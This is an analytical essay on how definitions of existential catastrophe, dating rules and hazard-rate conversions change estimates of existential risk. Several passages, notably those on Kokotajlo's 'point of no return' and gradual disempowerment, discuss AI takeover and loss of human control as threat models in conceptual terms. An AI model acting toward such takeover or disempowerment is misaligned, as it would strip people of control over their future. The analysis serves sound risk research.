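The forecaster's estimate of existential risk depends on the definition, even when their beliefs about the world stay the same. If the loss must actually be permanent, the risk is 7.4%. If an event must remove more than 90% of expected value, only the tyranny qualifies and the risk is 2%. If it must remove more than 50%, the collapse qualifies too and the risk is 7%.

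Strictly, Greaves's formula compares each event with the future's expected value just before it, which already allows for these dangers. If there are no other dangers, that expected value is 92.6% of what the future would be worth without them, and the three events remove about 95%, 68% and 14% of that expected value. Using this baseline doesn't move any of them across a threshold.

The first and third estimates are close only by coincidence. Counting catastrophes by actual permanence adds the 2 percentage points for wars from which humanity never recovers, and subtracts 1.6 points for tyrannies and collapses from which it recovers. If the chance of nuclear war were 30% instead of 10%, the estimate based on actual permanence would rise to 11.4%, but the one based on a 50% threshold would still be 7%. A threshold can exclude a large risk when that risk comes from a likely event with a modest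 chance of causing lasting ruin.

Defining permanence as a fixed duration could change the result again. The total chance that one of these events happens and humanity then recovers is 9.6%. If half of those recoveries took more than 1,000 years, a 1,000-year threshold would put existential risk at 12.2%. If all of them took less than a million years, a million-year threshold would return it to 7.4%. The institute's own definition would probably also exclude the tyranny, because population and output could both stay high. If the other two events met its limits, the risk would be 5.5%.

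### Where recoverable ends

Arepo objects that once "unrecoverable" is a matter of probability, there is little reason to draw a firm line between recoverable and unrecoverable states. Every setback changes the odds of a good future somewhat. Arepo proposes a model in which even the 2008 financial crisis carries some risk of premature extinction. On some assumptions, humanity's chance of survival is so low that we might already be in an "unrecoverable" state. Someone who cares only about expected value would rarely give up on an enormously valuable future, however bad things looked. Arepo takes this as a reason to estimate expected values directly, not as a refutation of the concept.

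A definition based on the absolute chance of success could classify today's world as already unrecoverable. Suppose humanity now has a 2% chance of a great future, and any other future would be worth nothing. A rule that called every state with less than a 5% chance unrecoverable would include the present. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition avoids this because it measures the share of existing expected value that an event removes. Being in a poor position isn't an event, so it removes nothing.

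This answer is awkward too, because it measures the share of expected value lost and so can count a less harmful event while excluding a more harmful one. An event that cut the chance of a great future from 2% to 0.1% would remove 95% of expected value and count under either threshold. An event that cut it from 90% to 46% would remove only 49% and count under neither, even though the chance would fall by 44 percentage points instead of 1.9.

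Arepo is right that no sharp line exists in nature. How much this matters depends on how many events fall near the chosen threshold. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape is far from either threshold, and so is an ordinary collapse if Rodriguez is right that the chance of recovery is at least 97%. The classification of the collapse with extreme warming in the example above could change more easily. If its chance of recovery rose from 30% to 51%, the estimate based on a 50% threshold would fall from 7% to 2%, while the estimate based on actual permanence would fall only from 7.4% to about 6.4%.

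The meaning of "recovery" may cause more disagreement than the exact threshold. Arepo notes that writers use the word to mean restoring industry, regaining modern technology, or building a space programme that could settle other planets. Two forecasters with the same beliefs could therefore give survivors a 95% and a 40% chance of recovery, if one means restoring industry and the other means ever settling space. Arepo also points out that a rebuilt civilisation could collapse again, perhaps many times, so restoring industry once does not guarantee that the long-term loss has been avoided.

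### Whether the loss has to be permanent

Dropping permanence from the definition and counting any sufficiently large loss of expected value would avoid all these problems. Under that definition, Greaves's case of the sadist, which she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering", would count as an existential catastrophe even though the torture is over by 2200.

To exclude this case, Greaves counts a loss as permanent only if, at every later date, the future *from that date onwards* has lost a large fraction of its expected value. After 2200 this is no longer true, so the loss was temporary. It could still be called permanent in another sense, because nothing can undo past suffering. If the future from the 2020s onwards was worth 100 and the torture reduced this to 10, it will still be true in the year 3000 that the sadist destroyed 90% of that value.

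She excludes the case for a practical reason, which is to focus on realistic losses. She doesn't claim that the torture is less bad than extinction, and the case is set up so that it is at least as bad. The permanence condition makes the definition more complicated and applies it to fewer cases. There is already a term for the sadist's crime, "s-risk", or suffering risk. The definitions in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* refer to the scale of the suffering and don't require it to be permanent.

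However, the permanence condition also excludes less fanciful losses. A tyranny could make life worthless for 600,000 years of a million-year future and then give way to a full recovery. It would destroy 60% of the future's value, but the years after its fall would be as good as if it had never happened. On Greaves's reading, this loss is not permanent, even though it lasts longer than our species has existed.

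The permanence condition matters most to people who expect humanity's future to be short. For somebody who expects a million more years, the war that kills 99% of people and is followed by recovery isn't an existential catastrophe even without the condition. But for somebody who sees a 20% risk of extinction in every century, only the permanence condition keeps the same war from counting at the 50% threshold. Greaves's claim that large but temporary losses are unrealistic therefore assumes a fairly long expected future. A pessimist who drops the condition would have to add recoverable wars and pandemics to their estimate, and could report a much higher existential risk than an optimist who expects the same disasters this century.

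## Which event must fall inside the eighty years

People who agree that a loss is permanent may still disagree about when it happened. Suppose a virus makes everyone infertile in 2050. Researchers hope for a cure until 2080, when they establish that none was ever possible, and the last person dies in about 2160. A forecaster could date the catastrophe to 2050, when the loss became unavoidable, to 2080, when people learned that it was, or to 2160, when it was complete. An estimate for the years to 2106 would include the catastrophe under either of the first two dates but not the third. Sienicki and Sienicki list such "temporal criteria" among the choices that determine what an assessment of existential catastrophe means.

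### Ord's rule for delayed effects

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, and in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he requires that point to come "within 100 years". He gave Wiblin and colleagues the example of an asteroid heading for the Earth. The catastrophe would happen at the last moment when anyone could have launched a mission to deflect it or begun storing enough food, even if the impact came much later.

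The point of no return depends on what people can do. Ord learned while writing his book that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid ten kilometres across, which has a thousand times the mass of one a kilometre across. If astronomers found such an asteroid on a collision course, the point of no return would depend on how fast people could store food or invent a new deflection method. If they could do neither in time, that point would already have passed when astronomers first saw the asteroid.

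Climate change is the main practical reason for Ord's rule, because its effects can arrive long after their causes. In *Climate Change Longtermism*, Halstead (2023) puts the most likely sea-level rise on current policy at 75 centimetres this century, but expects 10 metres over 10,000 years. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) writes that about 2°C of warming would probably cause irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would not regain its present form even if temperatures returned to today's level. A forecaster who counted only losses completed by 2106 would leave out most of the damage.

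Irreversible damage need not be existential, however, since people could move inland from a sea that rises ten metres over 10,000 years. To apply Ord's rule, a forecaster needs to know how much warming would ruin humanity's prospects, but Kemp finds no comprehensive scientific assessment of whether ecological crises could cause extinction. He also calls Ord's definition unworkable, partly because people with different values will disagree about what humanity's potential is. They could therefore agree on how much the planet warms and still disagree about when that potential was lost.

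A new remedy could also postpone the point of no return. Kemp discusses a proposal to inject particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. If this worked for centuries, otherwise fatal warming might remain survivable for as long as the injections continued. But a nuclear war or pandemic could interrupt them and bring decades' worth of warming within a few years. The emissions and the interruption would both cause the disaster, but under Ord's rule the catastrophe would occur at the interruption, provided people could have kept the system running.

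The climate could pass a point of no return without anyone noticing. In a later update on climate risk, Ord explains that much of the existential risk came from the possibility that the climate is unusually sensitive to emissions. For decades, scientists thought that doubling greenhouse gas concentrations would probably cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming, with about a one in six chance of more. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. Forecasters should update their estimates in response, but the new range didn't change how sensitive the climate actually is. If its sensitivity is very high, emissions could pass a fatal level decades before anyone has the evidence to show it.

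### The tyranny and the supervolcano

In their example of a surveillance state, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the takeover as the existential catastrophe, even though humanity survives for thousands of years until a supervolcano erupts. They argue that once escape is impossible, something will eventually wipe humanity out. Preventing the eruption would only have given people more years of tyranny, because the free future they might have had was lost at the takeover.

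If the takeover came in 2060 and the eruption in 5060, the case would count toward existential risk to 2106 but not toward extinction risk over the same period. The strongest argument for using the point of no return is that a forecaster who counted only the eruption would report no risk from the tyranny this century, even though this century would be the only time anyone could prevent it.

The eruption can still count as an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, because the threshold applies to the value left just before each event. It is another, far smaller catastrophe if life under the regime is worth even a little, but it removes no value if life there is worse than nothing.

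### Four cases and three dates

Some invented cases show how much the dating rule can change an estimate for 2026 to 2106. Suppose a forecaster thinks at most one of the cases is true and gives them the probabilities in the table. Each date is when the catastrophe counts as happening under the given rule.

| Case | Chance | Point of no return | Completion of the loss | People learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
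| Warming makes extinction unavoidable by 2080, scientists establish this in 2095, and humanity dies out in 2300 | 3% | Counts (2080) | Does not count (2300) | Counts (2095) |
| A permanent tyranny begins in 2060, and people recognise in 2120 that it is permanent | 2% | Counts (2060) | Counts (2060) | Does not count (2120) |
| A war in 2105 leaves survivors with no chance of lasting, they realise this in 2110, and the last of them dies in 2130 | 1% | Counts (2105) | Does not count (2130) | Does not count (2110) |
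| Extinction in 2090 became unavoidable before 2026, and people find out in 2085 | 1% | Does not count (before 2026) | Counts (2090) | Counts (2085) |
| **Existential risk** | | **6%** | **3%** | **4%** |

The completion date for the tyranny is debatable. The table uses 2060 because the regime is fully in place by then. But if the loss is complete only once all the good years humanity might have had are gone, it would take as long as humanity's future would otherwise have lasted, so no tyranny could count as complete by 2106. Extinction has a much clearer completion date, which is when the last person dies.

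In the third case, the choice of event determines whether a war near the end of the period counts. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a war in the next eighty years, spread evenly, and that the survivors always take 25 years to die out. A forecaster who dates the catastrophe to the point of no return reports 10%. One who dates it to the last death counts only wars in the first 55 years and reports about 6.9%. If the delay were 220 years, as in the warming case, the second forecaster would report zero.

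Dating a catastrophe by when people learn of it usually gives a date that somebody can observe, but it would exclude sudden extinction, the clearest existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to learn of it. Greaves makes the same objection to defining a catastrophe by how an observer's evidence changes over time, since an observer killed by extinction does not become more pessimistic.

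### Learning that something happened and making it happen

In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, only the inner core knows that the dictatorship is permanent. Whether the later discovery counts as a catastrophe depends on how one revises probabilities in light of an event. One can *condition* on the event by asking what to believe after learning that it happened, or *image* on it by asking what would follow if somebody made it happen.

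To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that before the discovery, the evidence available to ordinary people supports a 20% chance that the regime is permanent. The future is worth 100 if the regime can fall and 0 if it can't, so its expected value is 80. If the regime is permanent, there is a 50% chance that convincing proof that it is permanent will come out. If it isn't, there is a 1% chance that equally convincing proof will come out, perhaps because the regime forges it to discourage the resistance.

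The discovery could come about in two ways. There is a 10% chance (20% × 50%) that the regime is permanent and genuine proof appears, and a 0.8% chance (80% × 1%) that the regime is temporary and misleading proof appears. Once proof appears, the chance that the regime is permanent is therefore 10 ÷ 10.8, or about 93%. Expected value falls from 80 to about 7.4, a loss of 91%, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe at both the 50% and 90% thresholds.

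Imaging gives a different answer because the proof would not make the regime any stronger. We suppose, in each possible situation, that the proof comes out and everything before it stays the same. A regime that was going to fall can still fall, even though people now have misleading evidence that it can't. The chance that the regime is permanent stays at 20%, so the discovery leaves the expected value at 80.

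The distinction between conditioning and imaging is behind Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or take it with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Conditioning favours taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. Imaging favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Greaves uses imaging for existential catastrophes, but doesn't think conditioning would lead governments to waste money. Governments could not make bad news about the regime less likely without also giving up the chance of good news.

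Even with imaging, whether the takeover counts depends on how one describes it. Suppose that, on the evidence available before the takeover, any new dictatorship had a 20% chance of being permanent. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" then removes only 20% of expected value, which is below both thresholds, whereas imaging on "a *permanent* dictatorship takes over" removes all of it. The takeover in "Secret lock-in" therefore counts only if the description includes its permanence, which nobody outside the inner core knows about.

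### Catastrophes that are already part of the evidence

The date of the evidence matters too. A panel that met in 2107 to score forecasts could not use the evidence available that year to judge whether a takeover in 2060 was an existential catastrophe, because a takeover that everybody already knows about no longer changes expected value. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes". The panel would have to use evidence from before the takeover or, as she also allows, from before something "determined" that it would occur.

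This second option matters when people see a disaster coming. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a permanent tyranny is worth 5, and a tyrannical regime takes over in 2060. In 2026 the evidence suggests a 2% chance of this, so the future's expected value is 98.1 and the takeover would remove 95% of it. By 2059 the regime's victory is 95% likely and the expected value has fallen to 9.75. The takeover then removes only 4.75, or 49%, just under the 50% threshold. Because the takeover was expected, a panel that used the evidence from the day before would conclude that no existential catastrophe occurred in 2060. It would have to look for one among the earlier events that made the regime's victory so likely.

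### A fall in objective chances

Greaves's alternative definition, which uses objective chances instead of evidence, can deal with these earlier events. An existential catastrophe occurs between two dates, t1 and t2, if

E[V, p_t1] − E[V, p_t2] > α (E[V, p_t1] − E[V, p_t1,X])

Here p_t1 and p_t2 are the chances at the two dates, and p_t1,X is p_t1 revised by imaging on immediate and painless extinction. The other symbols are the same as in the earlier formula. The left side is how far expected value falls between the dates, and the right side is a fraction α of everything humanity stood to lose at the first date.

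This definition suits a fixed period better than the others, because a forecaster can set t1 at 2026 and t2 at 2106. In "Secret lock-in", the chance of recovery falls when AI makes the dictatorship permanent, even if nobody notices, and it doesn't fall further when people find out. The definition also avoids the problem of old catastrophes, because what people learn later doesn't change how far the chance of recovery fell between two past dates.

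However, a forecaster who compares only the start and end of the period can miss a catastrophe. If a dictatorship cut the chance of a good future from 60% to 3% in 2040 and an unlikely revolution restored it to 60% in 2090, there would be no net fall between 2026 and 2106. To count the takeover, the forecaster has to look for a large enough fall between *any* two dates in the period.

The definition works only with chances taken from larger-scale descriptions of the world. If the laws of physics fix everything, then at the level of particles the actual future always has a chance of 1, so expected value would never change and no event could be an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks that one larger-scale level of description might turn out to be the right one, or that whether an event is an existential catastrophe might depend on the level used.

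The date of a catastrophe can also depend on how detailed the description is. Suppose a general decides in 2055 to seize power, nobody can stop him after that, and he takes power in 2060. A description that includes his psychology puts the fall in expected value in 2055, while one that covers only armies and institutions may put it in 2060. A more detailed description may show that an outcome became unavoidable earlier. If it became unavoidable before 2026, the catastrophe does not count toward the eighty-year estimate.

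### Losses with no identifiable moment

Some losses would be too gradual to have a date. Ord compares a civilisation that permanently gives up technological progress to a child whose parents choose not to educate it. The child may suffer no immediate harm, and no single missed lesson would ruin its prospects. Convergence Analysis quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who writes that there "may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that the world has gone off the rails. Gradual disempowerment could happen in this way.

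In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) applies Ord's rule to AI. He argues that planning should focus on when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which could be years before any AI holds political power. For example, a dangerous system might still be confined to a laboratory while nobody knows how to make it safe and rival developers are about to release their own. Or much weaker AI might have made public debate so partisan that no government would take the danger seriously. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he adds that the point of no return would probably be an extended period of declining influence rather than a single day.

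A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a point of no return makes sense only relative to a set of possible interventions. A falling ball passes that point when it is moving too fast for a net to stop it, so the moment depends on the net's strength. The commenter doubted that anyone could find such a moment in real politics, where influence is far more complicated. Another noted that if every conceivable action counts, there is hardly ever a point of no return, because somebody could always type out the code for a safe AI. A forecaster therefore has to say which actions are realistic.

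Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment more specifically as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence and the mechanisms for restoring it. By this definition, losing an election to a party that AI systems control would not count as long as people could still win the next one. Disempowerment would date from when the last mechanism for restoring influence stopped working, although courts and elections can decay gradually.

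Comparing the chance of a good future at two dates removes the need to identify the moment when a catastrophe occurs. Suppose the future is worth 100 if things go well and nothing otherwise, and the chance that they go well falls steadily from 60% in 2026 to 4% in 2106, or 0.7 percentage points a year. The proportional loss is largest in the final year, but even then it is only about 15% of the remaining expected value, so no single year contains an existential catastrophe at either threshold. The loss over the whole period is 93%, which counts as an existential catastrophe at both thresholds.

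A vague date matters only when a gradual loss crosses the beginning or end of the period. If people clearly lose control sometime between 2050 and 2070, the loss belongs in the estimate whichever year the forecaster assigns to it. If the decline runs from 2090 to 2130, the forecaster has to estimate how much of it happens by 2106.

### When the future is already lost

In the most awkward case in the table, everyone dies in 2090, within the period, but extinction was already unavoidable before 2026. On Greaves's definition, expected value already accounts for an extinction that is certain from the start, so it doesn't fall when people die. Someone who knew all the objective chances and saw no other danger would therefore report an existential risk of 0%, even though nobody survives to 2106.

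Other disasters could make the same world's reported risk very high. People in 2026 would have 64 years left, and a nuclear war that killed everyone in 2030 would remove 60 of them. If each year had the same value, that would be 94% of the expected value still available, enough to count as an existential catastrophe at both thresholds. Yet sixty years is very little compared with the million years that humanity might once have had. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, notes that a definition based on expected value requires assumptions about how much the future is currently worth. Here those assumptions determine whether losing sixty years counts as an existential catastrophe.

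The problem also arises when nobody knows whether the future is already lost. A pessimist might see a 40% chance that humanity passed a point of no return before 2026 and will die out by 2090, and a 5% chance that it will pass one between 2026 and 2106. An optimist might put these chances at 1% and 10%. If existential risk is the chance of passing a point of no return during the eighty years, the pessimist reports 5% and the optimist 10%. Assuming that the future is not already lost raises the pessimist's figure to only 8.3% and leaves the optimist's at about 10%, so the optimist still reports the higher risk.

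Kokotajlo's critic argued that anyone who is pessimistic about alignment and expects advanced AI soon should think most of the loss of influence has already happened. In the critic's view, some was lost when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss from the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that remaining influence disappears.

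His reply makes sense for somebody deciding what to do, since nobody can act on an opportunity that has already gone, but it is less helpful to somebody who wants to know whether humanity will survive. A forecaster who uses the point of no return should also give the probability that it has already passed. The pessimist would then report 5% for the next eighty years and 40% for the past, so readers would not take the 5% to mean that humanity is likely to survive.

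## Turning yearly risk into an eighty-year figure

Forecasters who agree on which event must happen within the period may still use estimates that cover different lengths of time. Ord's one in six covers a hundred years, the 2008 poll of experts covered the years to 2100, and some authors give a chance per year. Converting any of these for comparison with an eighty-year estimate requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time.

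### The formula

The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened before. If it has the same value r every year, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − r and through T years with probability (1 − r)^T. The risk over T years is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^T

A rate of 0.1% a year gives a risk of 7.7% over eighty years. Multiplying the rate by eighty gives 8%, which is slightly too high because it counts the risk in later years even if humanity has already died out. The error is small at low rates, but at 2% a year multiplication gives an impossible 160%, when the correct figure is 80%.

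If the rate changes from year to year, the chances of getting through each year still multiply, and the risk is

1 − (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_T)

where r_1 is the rate in the first year, r_2 the rate in the second, and so on.

A risk R over T years corresponds to a constant yearly rate of 1 − (1 − R)^(1/T). For Ord's one in six over 100 years, the yearly rate is 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18%. At that rate the risk is 5.3% over 30 years, 12.6% over 74 years and 13.6% over eighty. These figures are far more precise than Ord intended. In a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he says his numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude".

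Yearly rates can make an extreme forecast look mild. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) converts forecasts of extinction by 2100 into yearly rates over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. The highest rate was 4.04% a year, which amounts to a 96% chance that humanity dies out by the end of the century.

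### When the danger falls

Ord's estimate is for the whole century, and it is consistent with a yearly risk that stays constant or one that changes. He might think that nearly all the danger comes in the first 30 years, while people are learning to handle new technologies, or in the last 30, after those technologies have spread. All three patterns in the table give a risk of one in six over the century, counting years from its start.

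| Pattern of danger | First 30 years | First 74 years | First 80 years | All 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate every year | 5.3% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 16.7% |
| All in the first 30 years | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| All in the last 30 years | 0% | 2.4% | 5.9% | 16.7% |

Converting a risk estimate from one period to another requires an assumption about how the risk is distributed over time. Without one, the century figure of 16.7% is compatible with any risk from 0% to 16.7% over the first eighty years.

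A database compiled by Aird (2020) converts several published estimates to risks per century by assuming a constant rate, and this assumption can greatly affect the result. The philosopher John Leslie gave at least a 30% chance of extinction over five centuries, which becomes 6.9% a century, far below Ord's figure. But if Leslie expected most of the danger in the first of those centuries, his figure for that century would be close to 30%, far above Ord's. The database's average of about 18% a century combines estimates of extinction with the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% estimate that present civilisation will not survive the twenty-first century. Aird warns that the estimates are not all of the same thing and that many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's estimates.

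A constant rate is easier to defend for natural hazards. In *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (AlterNet, 2020), Ord said that natural extinction risk could hardly be as high as 1% a century, because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries. The chance of surviving that long would be about one in 540 million at 1% a century, but 82% at Ord's own estimate of one in 10,000 a century.

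One weakness of this reasoning, as Beard and colleagues explain, is that any event that wiped out humanity would have left nobody to record it, so the record of survivors can look safe even if the danger was high. Our survival is also weak evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, which have existed for less than one of the 2,000 centuries. Since Ord attributes almost all of his one-in-six estimate to human activity, he must think the hazard rate has risen more than a thousandfold, and it would be surprising if it now stayed level for a hundred years.

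### Fixed and moving end dates

A period with a fixed end date gets shorter as time passes, so the risk of a catastrophe within it falls even if the yearly risk stays constant. At Ord's constant rate, the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 was 13.6% in 2020 and is 12.6% now. If humanity survives, it will be 8.7% in 2050 and 1.8% in 2090. A forecaster who estimated 13.6% by 2100 in 2020 and gives the same figure today has become more pessimistic, because the yearly risk would have to rise from 0.182% to 0.197% to produce the same total over six fewer years.

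An estimate for "the next eighty years" always covers eighty years from the date it is made, so at a constant rate it stays at 13.6%. If the danger is temporary, the estimate falls as the danger passes. Someone who put all of Ord's risk between 2020 and 2050 would have estimated 16.7% in 2020, and would estimate 13.6% today, 5.9% in 2040 and zero after 2050. Today's figure matches the constant-rate figure only by coincidence.

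Newspapers often accidentally turn a period with a fixed end date into one that shifts with the date of publication. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" in 2026, so his forecast ends in 2036. Anyone who repeats the phrase in 2029 without its date extends the forecast to 2039.

### What Ord assumes about prevention

Ord's one in six allows for the precautions he expects people to take, because he thinks a "business as usual" figure would overstate the danger. In *The Precipice*, he compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects people to remove one before they pull the trigger. With luck and more effort than he expects, they might remove both.

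His estimate without a response, one in three for the century, works out to 0.40% a year at a constant rate, or 28% over eighty years. That is twice the figure that allows for a response. The assumption about a response can therefore double an eighty-year estimate, even when people agree on how dangerous the technologies are.

Beard and colleagues generally read estimates as assuming that efforts to reduce risk stay unchanged. They suspect that such forecasts usually overstate the danger because they leave out new technology and better government, although economic growth can also make global systems more fragile. Ord's one in six already allows for the precautions he expects, so lowering it for this reason would count those precautions twice.

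One in six may also be an average over very different worlds. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity responds so well that the risk vanishes, and an even chance that it does nothing and faces a one-in-three risk every century. The average risk for the first century is one in six, though neither world has that risk. Over eighty years the average is 13.9%, almost the same as the 13.6% from a constant rate. Over a thousand years it is 49%, compared with 84% for a risk of one in six in every century. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it is to be in the safe world, so a reasonable observer's estimate of the hazard rate falls even if the rate in each world never changes.

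### Two causes, one extinction

Adding up the risks from separate causes can count the same extinction twice. Suppose a pandemic and AI are independent risks, and each would have a 10% chance of killing everyone within eighty years if the other were impossible. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. Adding the two risks gives 20% because it double-counts the 1% of cases in which each would have caused extinction without the other. If the two have equal constant hazard rates, each has a 9.5% chance of being the cause of extinction.

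"The risk from AI" could thus mean the 10% chance that AI would kill everyone if nothing else did so first, or the 9.5% chance that AI kills everyone before anything else does. Only figures of the second kind can be added across causes to give the total risk.

The figures for the two meanings differ more when the other danger is larger. If the pandemic has a 10% chance on its own and AI has a 90% chance, the total is 91%, and at constant rates the pandemic comes first only about 4% of the time. Removing the pandemic risk would reduce the total by one percentage point, to 90%. Timing also changes the figures. If each cause has a 10% chance on its own but all the danger from AI comes before any from the pandemic, AI comes first 10% of the time and the pandemic 9%.

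Real causes are rarely independent. If two causes each have a 10% chance of occurring, the total risk is 20% if they can never occur in the same future and 10% if they always occur together. Beard and colleagues note that global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a collapse that spreads the damage and a failure to prevent it, which makes it hard to assign them to one cause. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) has separate categories for extinction from a single disaster and extinction from several disasters that humanity could have survived one at a time. A list of risks by cause can easily leave out the second category or count it under every disaster involved.

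### Catastrophes that can happen again

Extinction can happen only once, so the expected number of extinctions in a period is the same as the probability of one. For catastrophes that leave survivors, which can recur, the expected number is higher than the probability of at least one. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* estimates that sudden disasters killing 10% of people occur at a rate of 0.002 a year, and multiplies this by 25 years to get a chance of about 5%. Strictly, the product is the expected number of disasters, and the chance of at least one is 4.9%. Over eighty years the expected number is 0.16 and the chance is 14.8%. Over a thousand years the expected number is 2, which can't be a probability, and the chance is 86%.

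Existential catastrophes can recur too if their definition depends on expected value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dictatorship takes over by 2106 and leaves only a small chance of escape, and that in half of these cases escape also becomes impossible by then. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count two catastrophes when both events happen, so the expected number is 0.15, but the probability of at least one is still 10%.

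If the definition doesn't require a loss to be permanent, a hopeful prospect that appears and disappears three times in eighty years could count as three existential catastrophes. For example, if the future is worth 100 and a discovery creates a 1% chance of a future worth 100,000, expected value rises to 1,099. If an accident then makes that better future impossible, expected value falls back to 100, a loss of 91%. This loss exceeds both the 50% and 90% thresholds for an existential catastrophe, although humanity is no worse off than before the discovery.

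An estimate of existential risk should therefore give the chance of *at least one* catastrophe. The formula gives this if r is the yearly chance of the first one. Adding up the yearly chances of every catastrophe, including later ones, gives the expected number of catastrophes.

### Thorstad on period and cumulative risk

The difference between a rate and a total matters greatly in arguments about the value of reducing existential risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) distinguishes *period risk*, the chance of catastrophe in each century, from *cumulative risk*, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a much longer time. He treats every catastrophe as extinction, so the same formula connects the two risks, with centuries in place of years.

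His main example comes from Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any given time over the next billion years, and each lives for a century, the future contains 10^16 lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, since 10^16 × 10^−8 is 10^8. This works only if the reduction applies to cumulative risk, so that it raises the chance that all those lives exist by 10^−8.

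Thorstad asks what it would take to give humanity even a 10^−8 chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries. The risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% this century, about a hundred thousand times higher. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk would therefore require an enormous reduction in period risk, and people today have little control over the risk in most of those centuries. If people today ran a one in ten risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average per generation down to one in a million.

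The same tiny reduction has a very different value if it applies only to this century. In the simple model from *High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk in each century. With a billion lives per century and a risk of 20%, Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is worth 50 lives. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only the value of one extra century, because humanity would still face a 20% risk in the next.

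For a similar reason, reducing one danger is worth less when others remain. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. Under their most favourable model, each year of life saved cost $5 or less. With a total existential risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, or to between $250 and $1,000 if the spending reduces only this century's risk.

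These results depend on the risk staying high. Thorstad acknowledges that a defender of Bostrom's conclusion can appeal to the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that on many worlds a civilisation discovers science, suddenly has the power to destroy itself, and then either learns to limit what people may do with that power or perishes.

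*High risk, low reward* gives the expected value of the future under this hypothesis as

(1 − (1 − r)^N) × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − r_l)/r_l

where N is the number of perilous centuries, r is the risk in each of them, and r_l is the lower risk in every later century. The first part is the value of the perilous centuries and the second is the value of what follows, multiplied by the chance of getting there.

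Suppose r, the risk per century during the perilous period, is 20%, and r_l, the risk per century afterwards, is one in 10,000, which is Ord's figure for natural hazards. If only this century is perilous, the future is worth about 8,000 centuries like this one, compared with four if the risk stays at 20% forever. Five perilous centuries reduce this to about 3,300, twenty to about 120, and fifty to just over four. The hypothesis therefore supports Bostrom's conclusion only if the danger ends fairly soon. Even with a single perilous century, cutting risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100,000 lives in this model. The later risk would have to be much lower than one in 10,000 for the same cut to be worth a hundred million.

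Thorstad calls the confusion a mistake in mathematics, but he says Bostrom's claim is misleading rather than strictly false. The main disagreement is about whether the hazard rate will fall, and Ord assumes in his figures that it will. Aird records that Ord gives humanity about a 50% chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. If the risk stayed at one in six a century, the chance of having avoided such a catastrophe would drop below half after four centuries and keep falling towards zero.

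An eighty-year estimate can't settle this disagreement, because it is the same whether the danger ends afterwards or lasts forever. If the risk this century is 20% and the yearly risk is constant, the risk over the next eighty years is 16.3% in both cases.

### Where the probabilities come from

The result can be no more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate it. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. They don't object to expert judgement, but they complain that few estimators had trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty, or even stated it.

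Some authors have tried to derive the risk from general principles. In the *doomsday argument*, they reason that we are unlikely to be living very near the beginning of human history, and use our position in it to infer how long humanity is likely to last. According to Beard and colleagues, one version gives less than a 2.5% chance that humanity fails to survive the next 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance that it fails to survive the next century. If the yearly risk is constant, these become less than 0.04% and about 16% over eighty years. The figures differ partly because the two versions rest on different assumptions about how risk changes over time.

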